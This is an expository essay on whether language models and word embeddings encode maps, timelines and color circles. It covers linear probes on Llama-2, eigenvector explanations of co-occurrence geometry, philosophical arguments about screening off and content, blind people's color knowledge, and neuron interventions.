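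This may understate what Llama-2's activations contain, because a probe fitted to the whole world gains most of its accuracy by separating countries. Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe. The new probe could no longer locate countries, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing whatever the static vectors could still predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2's activations contain a fair amount of information about where places lie within countries, most of which averaged word vectors lack.

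Gurnee and Tegmark's other datasets support the same conclusion. Llama-2-7B still reached an R² of 0.80 on US places, which all lie in one country. It reached 0.56 on headlines, which all fall within 11 years. So the weak order within centuries found for historical figures does not hold for every timeline. But Barenholtz did not test the static vectors on these datasets, and they might also do well. A predictor that used only the average location of each US state might also score highly, as the one that used only countries did for the world.

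### Predicting a missing continent

Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn from the probe's training data. The probe could not place the missing continent from any set of vectors, though a model with a complete map might be expected to make that possible. R² fell below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. For Llama-2 it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were held out, the probe's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the globe.

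This is evidence against Llama-2 storing latitude and longitude along two straight directions that work everywhere, but weaker evidence against a map of some other shape. The Americas lie west of almost everything else, so the probe had to extrapolate, and a linear formula fitted to one part of a curved map can give large errors on another.

Dates decoded from the models were much less accurate when they required extrapolation. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. For the three middle periods, Llama-2's median error was between 97 and 133 years, close to the 101 years when the held-out figures came from all periods. For the earliest and latest periods, the median errors were 509 and 337 years. GloVe showed the same pattern with larger errors, so filling a gap in a timeline doesn't distinguish a language model from word associations.

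### What the baseline can and cannot show

Llama-2's map had to come from patterns in text, so simpler summaries of text could be expected to contain a rougher one. Gurnee and Tegmark took accurate decoding as a sign of a coherent model rather than a mass of correlations. Barenholtz argues that decoding alone can't show which of these a model has, because static vectors, which are close to a pure case of such correlations, also allow fairly accurate decoding of held-out names. Barenholtz leaves aside the experiments in which Gurnee and Tegmark altered individual neurons, which bear on whether the model uses the information.

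However, the entity vectors have a large advantage over a language model. Each belongs to one article, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate vectors, whereas Llama-2 receives only tokens and has to infer which place or person they name. The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, which Gurnee and Tegmark used in compiling their lists of places. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding once something else has identified the place, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

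Location can be predicted much more accurately from Llama-2's later layers than from its input vectors. Averaging the input vectors over a name's tokens gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static word embeddings, while the later layers reach 0.88 for both. Some of that gain must come from identifying the place, but the comparison can't separate this from the other differences between the systems. For instance, Llama-2 learned from about 300 times as much text as GloVe, whereas Word2Vec learned from more text than BERT.

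Barenholtz proposes testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and the words around them suggest. One could test villages near a border whose names, language and the words they usually appear with all fit the country on the other side. Associations alone would tend to shift the predicted positions across the border, so a model that kept these villages on the correct side would be doing something the static vectors probably could not.

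## How word co-occurrence produces circles, lines and maps

Static word embeddings contain rough maps and timelines, although they are learned only from how often words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain this by assuming that how often two months, years or places appear together, compared with chance, depends only on how far apart they are in time or space. From this assumption, they derive the circles, curves and decodable coordinates mathematically.

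### From word counts to vectors

Let P_i be the probability of word i in a corpus, and P_ij the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from chance:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −1 if a third as often. Entries lie between −2 and 2. For most pairs, the entry is close to the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), a standard measure of association.

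With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, M has 625 million entries. An embedding has to summarize them with far fewer numbers, perhaps 1,000 per word. Word2Vec does this by pulling together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushing other vectors apart. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed that a close approximation of this training minimizes

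‖WWᵀ − M‖²

where W has one row per word. The training therefore tries to make the inner product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) equal to the words' entry in M.

The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v, one per word, that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by √λ. An embedding with 1,000 coordinates keeps the 1,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and training learns them roughly in order from largest eigenvalue to smallest. The 2025 paper derived this result by simplifying Word2Vec's training objective and the weights it gives to word pairs. When trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified version still produced vectors much like Word2Vec's.

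### When co-occurrence depends only on distance

Finding the eigenvectors of a large matrix usually takes a computer, but a regular pattern can make it possible by hand. January and February appear together about as often as November and December. Suppose the entry of M for any two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that it is always C(r) for months r apart. Each row of the table of months is then the row above it, shifted by one place. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry.

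Number the months from 0 to 11 and take a wave that completes n cycles per year, with the value cos(2πnj/12) for month j. Multiplying the row for month i by this wave gives

Σ C(r) cos(2πn(i + r)/12) = [Σ C(r) cos(2πnr/12)] × cos(2πni/12)

where the sums run over all twelve steps r around the year. Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but they cancel because C is the same r months forward as r months back. The bracket on the right doesn't depend on i, so the table returns the same wave, only rescaled. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue.

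Sine and cosine waves with the same number of cycles have the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. The pair with one cycle per year gives month j coordinates proportional to cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12), which place the twelve months evenly around a circle. The only property of months that this argument uses is their symmetry. The values of C determine only how large each wave is.

The slowest waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. A wave's eigenvalue is the sum of the values of C, each weighted by the cosine. For one cycle per year, the weights are positive for months up to two apart and negative for months four or more apart. If close months appear together most, the largest values of C get positive weights. For two cycles per year, the weight is already negative for months two apart, so more of the sum cancels.

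### The twelve months

In Wikipedia, C falls off roughly exponentially as the gap between months grows. Karkada and colleagues give the year a length of 2 and use the formula

C(Δ) = Σ exp(−|Δ + 2m| / σ)

where Δ is the gap and σ is the width of the falloff. The sum runs over all whole numbers m, because a mention of January near April may concern this year's January, next year's or last year's.

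To work an example, set σ to 0.5, which is three months. For months 0 to 6 apart, C is then 1.04, 0.76, 0.56, 0.43, 0.34, 0.29 and 0.28. Every gap except 0 and 6 occurs twice, once in each direction, so the eigenvalue for one cycle per year is

1.04 + 2(0.866 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.5 × 0.34 − 0.866 × 0.29) − 0.28 = 1.79

The gap of three months drops out because its cosine is 0. For two cycles per year, the eigenvalue is

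1.04 + 2(0.5 × 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.43 − 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.29) + 0.28 = 0.61

The variance of the vectors along each component is proportional to that component's eigenvalue. The table leaves out the constant wave, which vanishes when we subtract the average of the twelve vectors.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 10% |
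| 4 to 6 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 15% |

The first pair of waves accounts for about three times as much variance as the second, so a plot of the top two components shows the months in order around a circle. The second pair completes two cycles a year, so it puts January and July at the same point. Adding one of these waves as a third dimension makes the circle rise and fall twice per lap, bending it into the shape of a Pringles chip's rim. Modell and colleagues had already noticed such bending in Mistral 7B, where it is not visible in two-dimensional plots of the months.

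### Open curves and straight coordinates

Years don't wrap around, so 1700 isn't close to 2020. The eigenvectors are still waves, but because the range of years has two ends, the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and sines and cosines no longer share an eigenvalue. The first component rises from early years to late ones, except near the ends, where it turns back slightly. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, the two components form an open arch.

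A linear probe can turn such waves back into a position. On a scale from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

so the probe needs only to give each wave the right weight. The first wave alone accounts for 61% of the variance in position, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. For a timeline, doubling the number of components roughly halves the squared error. A map needs about four times as many components for the same gain, because its waves vary in two directions.

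A few slow waves can put places roughly in order, but exact coordinates need many faster ones. This may explain why rank correlation rose faster than R² in Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. A map made of waves would also be curved, which could be why Barenholtz's probes couldn't place a held-out continent.

### Tests on embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted how often words appeared within 16 words of each other in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The counts for months and years were close to symmetric, and the embeddings followed the predicted waves. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years don't fit the pattern of the others. "May" was out of place among the months because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when finding the components.

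The theory did not accurately predict the overall size of the components. The derivation assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in practice about half of them are negative. The relative sizes and the frequencies still fit well.

The researchers then looked for the same shapes in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a circle and the years an open curve. Gemma splits years into separate digits, which made its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 more alike than the theory predicts. When the prompt was just the word "May", May was out of place in every layer. When the prompt made clear that May was a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer, a correction that a static embedding can't make.

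For a map, Karkada and colleagues built a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which co-occurrence fell exponentially with the distance between the states' centers. The states don't form a regular grid, so the researchers computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied gradually across the country, and word embeddings, Gemma 2 and a related text-embedding model had similar components. This is weaker evidence than the months provide, because the researchers chose the table's two parameters by eye. They also dropped Gemma's first component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

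In GPT-2, recent years are spaced farther apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues proved that if the similarity of nearby points depends smoothly on the distance between the things they stand for, lengths along the curve are proportional to that distance. Days of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model roughly matched this prediction: distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distances in the calendar. But for years in GPT-2, the distances fit the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The symmetry could still hold if co-occurrence in GPT-2's training text depended on distance along this stretched scale. The spacing would then reflect how people write about recent and distant years.

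### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Sentences that mention two months are not the only source of the circle. Karkada and colleagues replaced the 144 entries of M for pairs of months with zeros, as if months appeared together only by chance. With 1,000 coordinates per word, the embeddings still put the months, except May, on a circle in the right order. The inner products between the months' vectors were also close to the original entries.

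The other words in the vocabulary supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". The vectors for December and January must both have large inner products with those for "ski" and other winter words, which brings the two months close together. An embedding with as many coordinates as words could also fit the zeros, but one with only 1,000 coordinates keeps the strongest patterns in M, on which 144 zeros among 625 million entries have little effect.

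To check this explanation, the researchers built embeddings from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again setting the entries for pairs of months to zero, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. Adding more seasonal words, up to 100, made the reconstruction more accurate. Adding words chosen at random also helped, but less.

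A simple model of how seasons affect writing explains why the pattern is so strong. It has one latent (unobserved) variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a time of year t_i at which people use it most:

P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i))

The function g is highest at 0, falls as t moves away from the word's peak, and averages 0 over the year. The model also assumes that, at any given time of year, words occur independently of each other. Averaging over the year then gives

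P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) g(u + Δ) over all times u. Co-occurrence therefore depends only on the gap between the two words' peaks, so the symmetry no longer has to be a separate assumption. Suppose, for instance, that g is a cosine wave with height 0.8. K is then a cosine wave with height 0.32, so two words with the same peak appear together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and two words with peaks six months apart 0.68 times as often.

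The leading eigenvalues of M grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. With 1,000 seasonal words, a million entries of M carry the seasonal pattern, and only 144 of them are for pairs of months. Karkada and colleagues show that changing those 144 entries has a vanishing effect on the leading eigenvectors as the number of seasonal words grows.

In this model, the words co-occur because of the time of year. That cause is outside the text, so it matters to the question of what the circle represents. An evenly spaced circle matches the calendar in 24 ways, and seasonal words help narrow these down. "Ski" and "beach" show which side of the circle is winter, although they tie the months only to other words.

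Analogies are robust in the same way. In many word embeddings, subtracting "man" from "king" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "queen". In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) derive this pattern by assuming that words have several two-way attributes, such as male or female, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. The pattern survives when they remove the co-occurrences of the words in the analogy. In a model that combines such attributes with seasons, the attributes and the seasons lie along perpendicular directions, so the seasonal circle remains.

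### Chords, stars and categories

Moving every month forward by the same number of places leaves an ideal table of month co-occurrences unchanged. These shifts form a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to other groups in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026). If a group's operations leave the co-occurrences unchanged, the embedding's coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations, just as the months' coordinates come from waves.

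Their first new example is music. They treated the chords in 371 Bach chorales as words and studied the 24 major and minor triads, which are three-note chords. Transposition moves all the notes of a chord up or down by the same amount. Inversion turns the chord's intervals upside down, which makes a major triad minor. If neither operation changes how often chords co-occur, the co-occurrence table needs only 19 distinct numbers instead of up to 300. These 19 numbers accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords came close.

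The theory predicts that major and minor triads lie on two circles of equal size in the same plane, and the chord embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. The leading wave goes around five times over the twelve semitones of the octave, which puts chords seven semitones apart next to each other. This arrangement is called the circle of fifths. The slowest wave doesn't lead because slow waves dominate only when close neighbors appear together most, and in Bach a chord evidently appears more often with the chord a fifth away than with the chord a semitone away.

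The second example builds on Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly reproduce the sphere itself, and faster ones should appear in further components. Storan and colleagues found them in the predicted order in five of seven language models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the average cosine between the objects' positions in the model and their true positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 after shuffling.

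It is less certain that the models got this sphere from co-occurrence. From 24 astronomy books, Storan and colleagues chose the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with position in the sky. Embeddings from these books had an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling, but choosing the books by that correlation made some match likely. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long showed almost no correlation, mostly because it uses the same names for things other than stars. In a simulation, matching Mistral's accuracy took 32 to 64 times as much text like that in the four books. Mistral may well have been trained on that much, but nobody has checked.

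Categories follow a similar pattern, though they don't form a circle or a sphere. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* considers words in a tree of categories, where a beagle is a dog and a dog is an animal. If words appear together more often the closer they are in the tree, the leading eigenvectors separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later. This would fit the finding that image and text models match more closely on broad classes than on the order within them.

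### Language models and other sources of maps

All these proofs concern word embeddings, and the match with language models has been observed but not proved. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated patterns, so pair statistics could plausibly shape their activations. But the researchers deleted the months' co-occurrences from a table of counts, not from a language model's training text. The circle in Gemma 2 could therefore depend on sentences about the order of the months, even though the circle in the embeddings doesn't. Pair counts also don't fully explain the results in Llama-2, whose later layers locate places much more accurately than static vectors do.

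Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that a nonlinear network can also produce the circle. Their network received a list of which of 10,000 words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia, compressed it into 1,000 numbers and tried to reconstruct the list. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" in the direction of "December". This saves space, because the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". When the network had more numbers, it gave each month a nearly separate direction and the circle disappeared. So a network may not reproduce the shape of a corpus's statistics unless it has to compress them.

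In the same study, Prieto and colleagues showed that a network can learn a map without any co-occurrence pattern. They trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, such as northwest from Denver to Seattle, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than others. A linear probe on the trained network still located held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Coordinates are useful for this task because subtracting one city's from another's gives the compass direction. The network relied on them. Its accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in its representations that encode coordinates, but it fell to 22% when they removed only those directions.

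A language model's training text mentions nearby cities together, and it also includes directions, distances and travel times that a model could predict better by working out where the cities are. Either kind of evidence could produce a map from which a probe can read latitude and longitude. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement follows the co-occurrences in the data, but for real places the co-occurrences usually match the actual geography.

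## Whether the structure belongs to the world or to human descriptions

Williams worries that a model's match with the world may be only a side effect of its match with the statistics of text. We can turn this worry into an argument that text-trained models represent only language:

1. The statistics of text explain the geometry of the model's activations.
2. Given the text, the world makes no further difference to the model.
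3. A model's states do not represent anything that makes no further difference to them.
4. So the geometry represents the statistics of text, and not the colors, places or times that the text is about.

Barenholtz, whose static vectors recovered a good part of Llama-2's map, makes only the weaker claim that accurate decoding is consistent with both readings. If the stronger argument worked, no experiment on a text-trained model could show that the model represents a place.

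### Screening off

The claim that the world makes no further difference relies on an idea that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called screening off. Take a simple causal chain in which a town's location affects how people describe it, and their descriptions affect a model's activation for its name:

location → text → activation

The text screens off the location from the activation if, once we know the text, learning the location doesn't change the probability of any activation:

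P(activation | text, location) = P(activation | text)

Suppose writers describe 90% of northern towns as northern, and also 10% of southern towns by mistake. A model produces a "northern" activation for 80% of the towns that writers describe as northern and for 20% of the others. A northern town gets a northern activation with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For a southern town the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The activation is therefore strongly correlated with location. But among towns that writers describe as northern, 80% get a northern activation whether they are in the north or the south.

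For a model trained only to predict text, the second premise is close to true by definition. If Lyon moved overnight and nobody changed a word of the training text, training would produce the same model. (Chatbots have another link to the world, through the people who rate their answers.)

However, "the text" here has to mean the whole training text, including sentences that state where places are. The explanation in the first premise appeals to simple statistics, such as how often two words appear together. Those statistics may not screen off the world, since a probe could still partly order places within countries after Barenholtz removed what country labels and static vectors could predict. Vectors from a larger corpus might have captured more of this order, but the result is a reason not to treat dependence on the text as dependence on word counts.

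### What else the argument would rule out

The premise that states can't represent what makes no further difference to them is much too strong. When you look at a snake, light from it forms a pattern on your retina, which affects your brain. Given that pattern, the snake makes no further difference to what your visual system does next, so the premise implies that your visual system can represent only patterns on the retina, not snakes.

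The premise also undermines the argument's conclusion. A language model computes each layer from the one before, so given all the activations at layer 19, the text makes no further difference to layer 20. By the premise, layer 20 would then represent only layer 19, not the statistics of text.

We could exempt links inside the system from the premise, so that content stops at the system's inputs. That would preserve textual content, but vision would still represent only what reaches the eye. A better defense is that eyes and training corpora work differently. You can step closer to what looks like a snake, poke it with a stick and discover that it is a rope, so you can keep correcting your view of the scene. A fixed corpus doesn't respond to anything the model does. This difference is important, but the argument no longer relies on screening off, because each new image on the retina screens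 off the scene just as completely as the last one did.

Testimony raises the same problem. Suppose a friend writes to you that the bridge in her town has collapsed. The state of the bridge can affect your belief only through her letter, and you would believe the same thing if she were lying. Your belief is still about the bridge, and it is false if the bridge is standing. Much ordinary knowledge of geography also comes from testimony. Louwerse and Zwaan list verbal description among the main ways people learn where things are, along with moving around, looking at maps or photographs, and watching films.

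An opponent can reply that you understand the letter because you have seen bridges, and that you could go and look at this one. A text-trained model has never seen a bridge, so even its grasp of the word has to come from other text. The reply is fair, because testimony shows only that a state can be about something distant despite screening off, not that a system could get all of its content from testimony.

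### Why the text has its structure

The first premise is the best supported, although the proofs that derive circles and maps from co-occurrence cover only word embeddings. If it also holds for language models, we can still ask why words appear together in these patterns. In the seasonal model that Karkada and colleagues use, words such as "ski" and "December" are independent of each other once we fix the time of year, so a single variable outside the text accounts for thousands of separate associations.

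Reichenbach recommended looking for a common cause whenever two things are correlated and neither causes the other. If the seasons are the common cause here, they shape the statistics, so the statistics and the world aren't competing explanations of the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues trace such shapes to statistics, but they still say that models which arrange hues in a wheel have developed "a form of perceptual grounding".

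They also suggest that their mathematics may apply to grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. They think a network that learns to predict an animal's next position from its past routes will develop similar waves. If they are right, the statistics of a rat's experience explain the geometry of its grid cells, as input statistics can for almost anything that learns, but few neuroscientists would conclude that the cells represent those statistics instead of space.

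However, a common cause doesn't settle what the circle represents. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, so it is also a cause of the pattern, but nobody would say that the activation for "December" represents the tilt. The pattern also depends on where the writers experience the seasons. People in Australia ski in July and August, so "ski" goes with "December" only because most writing in English comes from, or concerns, the Northern Hemisphere.

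### How matches combine along the chain

The full chain behind a model's map has at least four links: places, what people believe about them, what they write, and the model's activations. Suppose a mapping f takes each place to a belief about it, g takes the belief to some statistic of the text, and h takes the statistic to an activation. If each mapping preserves north–south order, so does the combination:

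if x is north of y, then h(g(f(x))) lies farther along the latitude direction than h(g(f(y)))

The activations then match the structure of the text, the beliefs and the places, so they could represent the text or the beliefs rather than the places.

Places are related in many ways, so there are more candidates for the structure that a model's feature geometry resembles. *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components* compared Italian cities by their distance from Milan and Rome, by the shortest travel time, and by the distance between their names in a word-vector model. Distance and travel time correlated strongly with each other, and each correlated moderately with the distance between the names, so a map of Italy drawn from word vectors also roughly reflects travel times.

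Some possible sources of a model's feature geometry can be ruled out because the structure first appears later in the chain from the world to the model. For color, that chain runs from surfaces to viewers to color words to activations. The hue circle first appears in viewers, so a circle in a model's activations can match how colors look or how people talk about them, but its shape can't come from the order of wavelengths.

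Approximate matches combine less reliably than exact ones. If places correlate with the text at r₁, and the text correlates with the activations at r₂, the correlation between places and activations can be anything in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If the places and the text correlate at 0.7, and so do the text and the activations, the correlation between the places and the activations can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Two fairly good matches therefore don't guarantee that the activations match the places at all. If the places and the activations are related only through this measure of the text, and the relationships are linear, their correlation is the product of the other two, 0.49. A higher measured correlation would suggest that the activations hold information about places that this measure of the text leaves out.

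Under the same assumptions, the match gets weaker with every link. Suppose beliefs correlate with the places at 0.9, the text with beliefs at 0.8, and the activations with the text at 0.9. The activations then correlate at 0.9 with the text, 0.72 with the beliefs and 0.65 with the places. On Shea's account, what the activations represent depends on which match explains the system's success, so they don't necessarily represent the text just because they match it most closely.

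Text that combines many writers' beliefs can also be more accurate than the individual writers. Suppose each writer's beliefs about where towns lie equal the truth plus an error with the same variance as the truth. Each writer's beliefs then correlate with the truth at only 0.71. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 writers' beliefs correlates with the truth at 0.995. A model that learned this average would match the towns much better than it matched any one writer's beliefs. But if half of the error variance comes from mistakes that all the writers share, the correlation can't rise much above 0.82, however many writers there are. To tell the candidates apart, we need cases in which the links differ.

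### Maps of Middle-earth

*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* found that how often city names appear together in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predicts where the cities lie on the map of Middle-earth, a fictional world. Tolkien drew maps as he wrote, and his characters travel from each place to the next, so neighboring places turn up in the same passages. Recovering a map from word counts therefore doesn't show that the text describes real places.

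Such maps seem to reflect more than words. The study also asked people to estimate the locations of the cities, some after reading Tolkien's texts and others after memorizing a map, and the two groups gave very similar answers. But the estimates computed from word counts predicted the readers' answers better than the map learners', so the readers' sense of the geography seems to have kept some trace of how often the names appeared together.

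A reader who puts Mordor west of the Shire has made a mistake about Middle-earth, not about how often Tolkien used the two names in one passage. So even if a reader's map follows the quirks of the text, we wouldn't say it represents word counts. Following those quirks isn't enough to make a model's map linguistic either.

Fiction is still a difficulty for the view that a state gets its content from a causal link to the thing it represents, because Mordor doesn't exist and can't cause anything. A defender of distal content could say that the story, or Tolkien's own map, sets the standard of correctness. The defender would then have to explain why one map in a model represents a real country and another represents an invented one. People treat the two differently, for example by planning trips only to the real country. The shape of the map can't mark this difference, so something else in the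 model would have to mark it.

### Uneven coverage and popular errors

Text about real places reflects their layout in two ways. Writers state where places are, and they mention nearby places together more often than distant ones. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated the two by inventing maps of 20 cities and writing a true statement about every ordered pair of cities, such as "A is near B" or "A is north of B". In some of the artificial corpora, each of the 380 statements appeared equally often. In others, statements about nearby cities appeared more often.

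Four standard methods for measuring word similarity were each tested on corpora describing cities on three maps with two kinds of statement, giving 24 combinations. When nearby cities appeared together more often, 23 of the 24 reconstructions matched the original map significantly. When all statements were equally common, only two did, although every statement was true. This is probably because counts of word pairs record that A appears with B and that A appears with "near", but not that A is near B. A method that stored whole statements, and compared cities by what the statements said about each one's relation to a third, recovered the maps from the evenly sampled corpora too.

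With the standard methods, a map depends more on what people mention than on what they assert. If reporters named two distant capitals together every day, their vectors would move closer together, even if each article gave the distance in kilometers. Real coverage is uneven in this way. The three newspapers that Louwerse and Zwaan used produced maps of noticeably different quality for the same 50 cities.

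This also limits the comparison with testimony. A reporter who names Lyon and Marseille in one paragraph hasn't told anyone that they are close. Word counts contain information that writers didn't mean to convey. Language models process whole sentences, so they could learn both from this unintended information and from what writers say. Uneven coverage distorts the unintended information, while popular errors distort the statements.

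Williams gives two examples in which co-occurrence counts and facts diverge. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, Abuja. If a model still consistently paired countries with their capitals, its pairings would depend on something other than the counts. If it paired these countries with Sydney and Lagos instead, the result would be harder to interpret. The model wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because Sydney and Lagos are the best-known cities in their countries, which is also a fact about the world.

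Feuerstein and colleagues found that their method put most landmarks, such as Stonehenge and Machu Picchu, in roughly the right place, but badly misplaced the Statue of Liberty. They suggest that its many replicas around the world may have shifted it away from New York, or that the common words "statue" and "liberty" did. The error would reflect where such statues stand if the replicas caused it, but vocabulary if the words did. Checking where the method puts the Eiffel Tower would help to decide, because it also has many replicas but a more distinctive name.

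Other errors come from people's mistaken beliefs. *A map of words* describes an experiment in which people read that some fictional cities made similar political decisions, and then assumed that those cities were close together. If writers make the same assumption about real cities, a model that places political allies too close to each other may accurately reflect what people believe rather than an accident of wording.

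### Color knowledge without sight

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison to a text-trained model's knowledge of color, since they learn from others which colors look alike. *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (Shepard and Cooper, 1992) reports the best-known comparison. Participants ranked all 36 pairs of nine color names by similarity. Multidimensional scaling recovered the usual color circle from the rankings of anyone with at least some color vision. The rankings of the totally blind participants all fell outside the range of people with typical vision, although some overlapped with those of color-blind participants. The blind group may have been small, since an early version of the experiment tested only six.

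When the color-blind participants ranked the colors themselves, their circle collapsed along the red–green dimension, but when they ranked the names it did not. They evidently knew from other people that red and green look very different. Their knowledge of the names matched typical viewers' experience of color better than their own, and it is natural to say that it was about typical viewers' experience. A structure learned through language can therefore be about something the learner can't perceive.

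Later research suggests that blind people know more about visual similarities than Shepard and Cooper's results indicate. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colors form a circle. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults give almost indistinguishable similarity judgments for visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". But the same paper notes that blind people's brains respond differently to words for things they can't perceive, such as "rainbow", than to words for things they can, such as "rain". Blind and sighted people may therefore reach the same judgments from different internal states.

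Blind people also know more about color than which colors are alike. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes a study in which blind participants didn't always agree with sighted ones that bananas are yellow. But they explained why bananas have the color they do in the same way, and they gave the same judgments of how likely two bananas are to share a color. They could also reason this way about objects they had never heard of. Barratt, who reported the study for the British Psychological Society, thinks this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. If so, people can learn from language why things have the colors they do, even when they don't learn the color of a particular thing.

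Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. Language may carry only part of this association, with the rest coming from sight.

*Embodied language of emotions* compared people's associations between emotions and the body with estimates from word vectors built on Italian text. The estimates correlated at 0.38 with the answers of people blind from birth and at 0.29 with those of sighted people. This difference was statistically significant, but never having seen doesn't seem to explain it, because the correlation was 0.37 for people who had lost their sight later in life. The correlations between groups were above 0.79, far higher than any group's correlation with the text estimates. Word vectors therefore captured only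 a small part of what blind and sighted people had in common.

A defender of distal content can use these results against the claim that structure learned through words can only be about words. Extending the results to language models requires a further argument, because blind people can connect what they hear about color to objects and people they already know in other ways. A blind person can pick up a banana, ask why a wedding dress is white, and notice that other people can tell two shirts apart without touching them. A text-trained model has to learn about the banana, the dress and the people from text as well.

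## Interventions on place, time and color features

People blind from birth use what they know about color, for instance to judge whether two bananas are likely to be the same color. A language model's internal color wheel, map or timeline, however, might have no effect on what the model does. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the model's activations during a run to see how the output changes.

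An intervention changes the activations while keeping the prompt fixed, so any change in the output must come from the activations, whereas a probe finds only a correlation. We still have to interpret the result carefully, because shifting the activations along the latitude direction can also alter other things the model encodes in nearly the same direction, such as climate.

### Changing an activation and changing a relation

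Suppose a model correctly answers that Oslo is farther north than Rome. We could shift the activation for "Oslo" along the latitude direction until it lies south of the one for "Rome". If the answer flips, the model uses the information about Oslo in that activation. But the shift changes both Oslo's activation and its relation to Rome's, so we can't tell which change flipped the answer.

Suppose we shift both activations by the same large amount. Each is now in the wrong place, but the difference between them is unchanged. A model that uses the difference will still output "Oslo". A model that relies on each city's exact position in activation space probably won't, because neither activation matches a city it has learned. This experiment is a more direct test of causal sensitivity, which concerns relations between activations.

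### Neurons for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons in Llama-2-7B. They looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as one of their probes, and found several that track location or date fairly well without any fitting. The activity of one neuron in layer 19 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

They then gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held this neuron at a series of fixed values. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Three titles are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if the model doesn't use the neuron.

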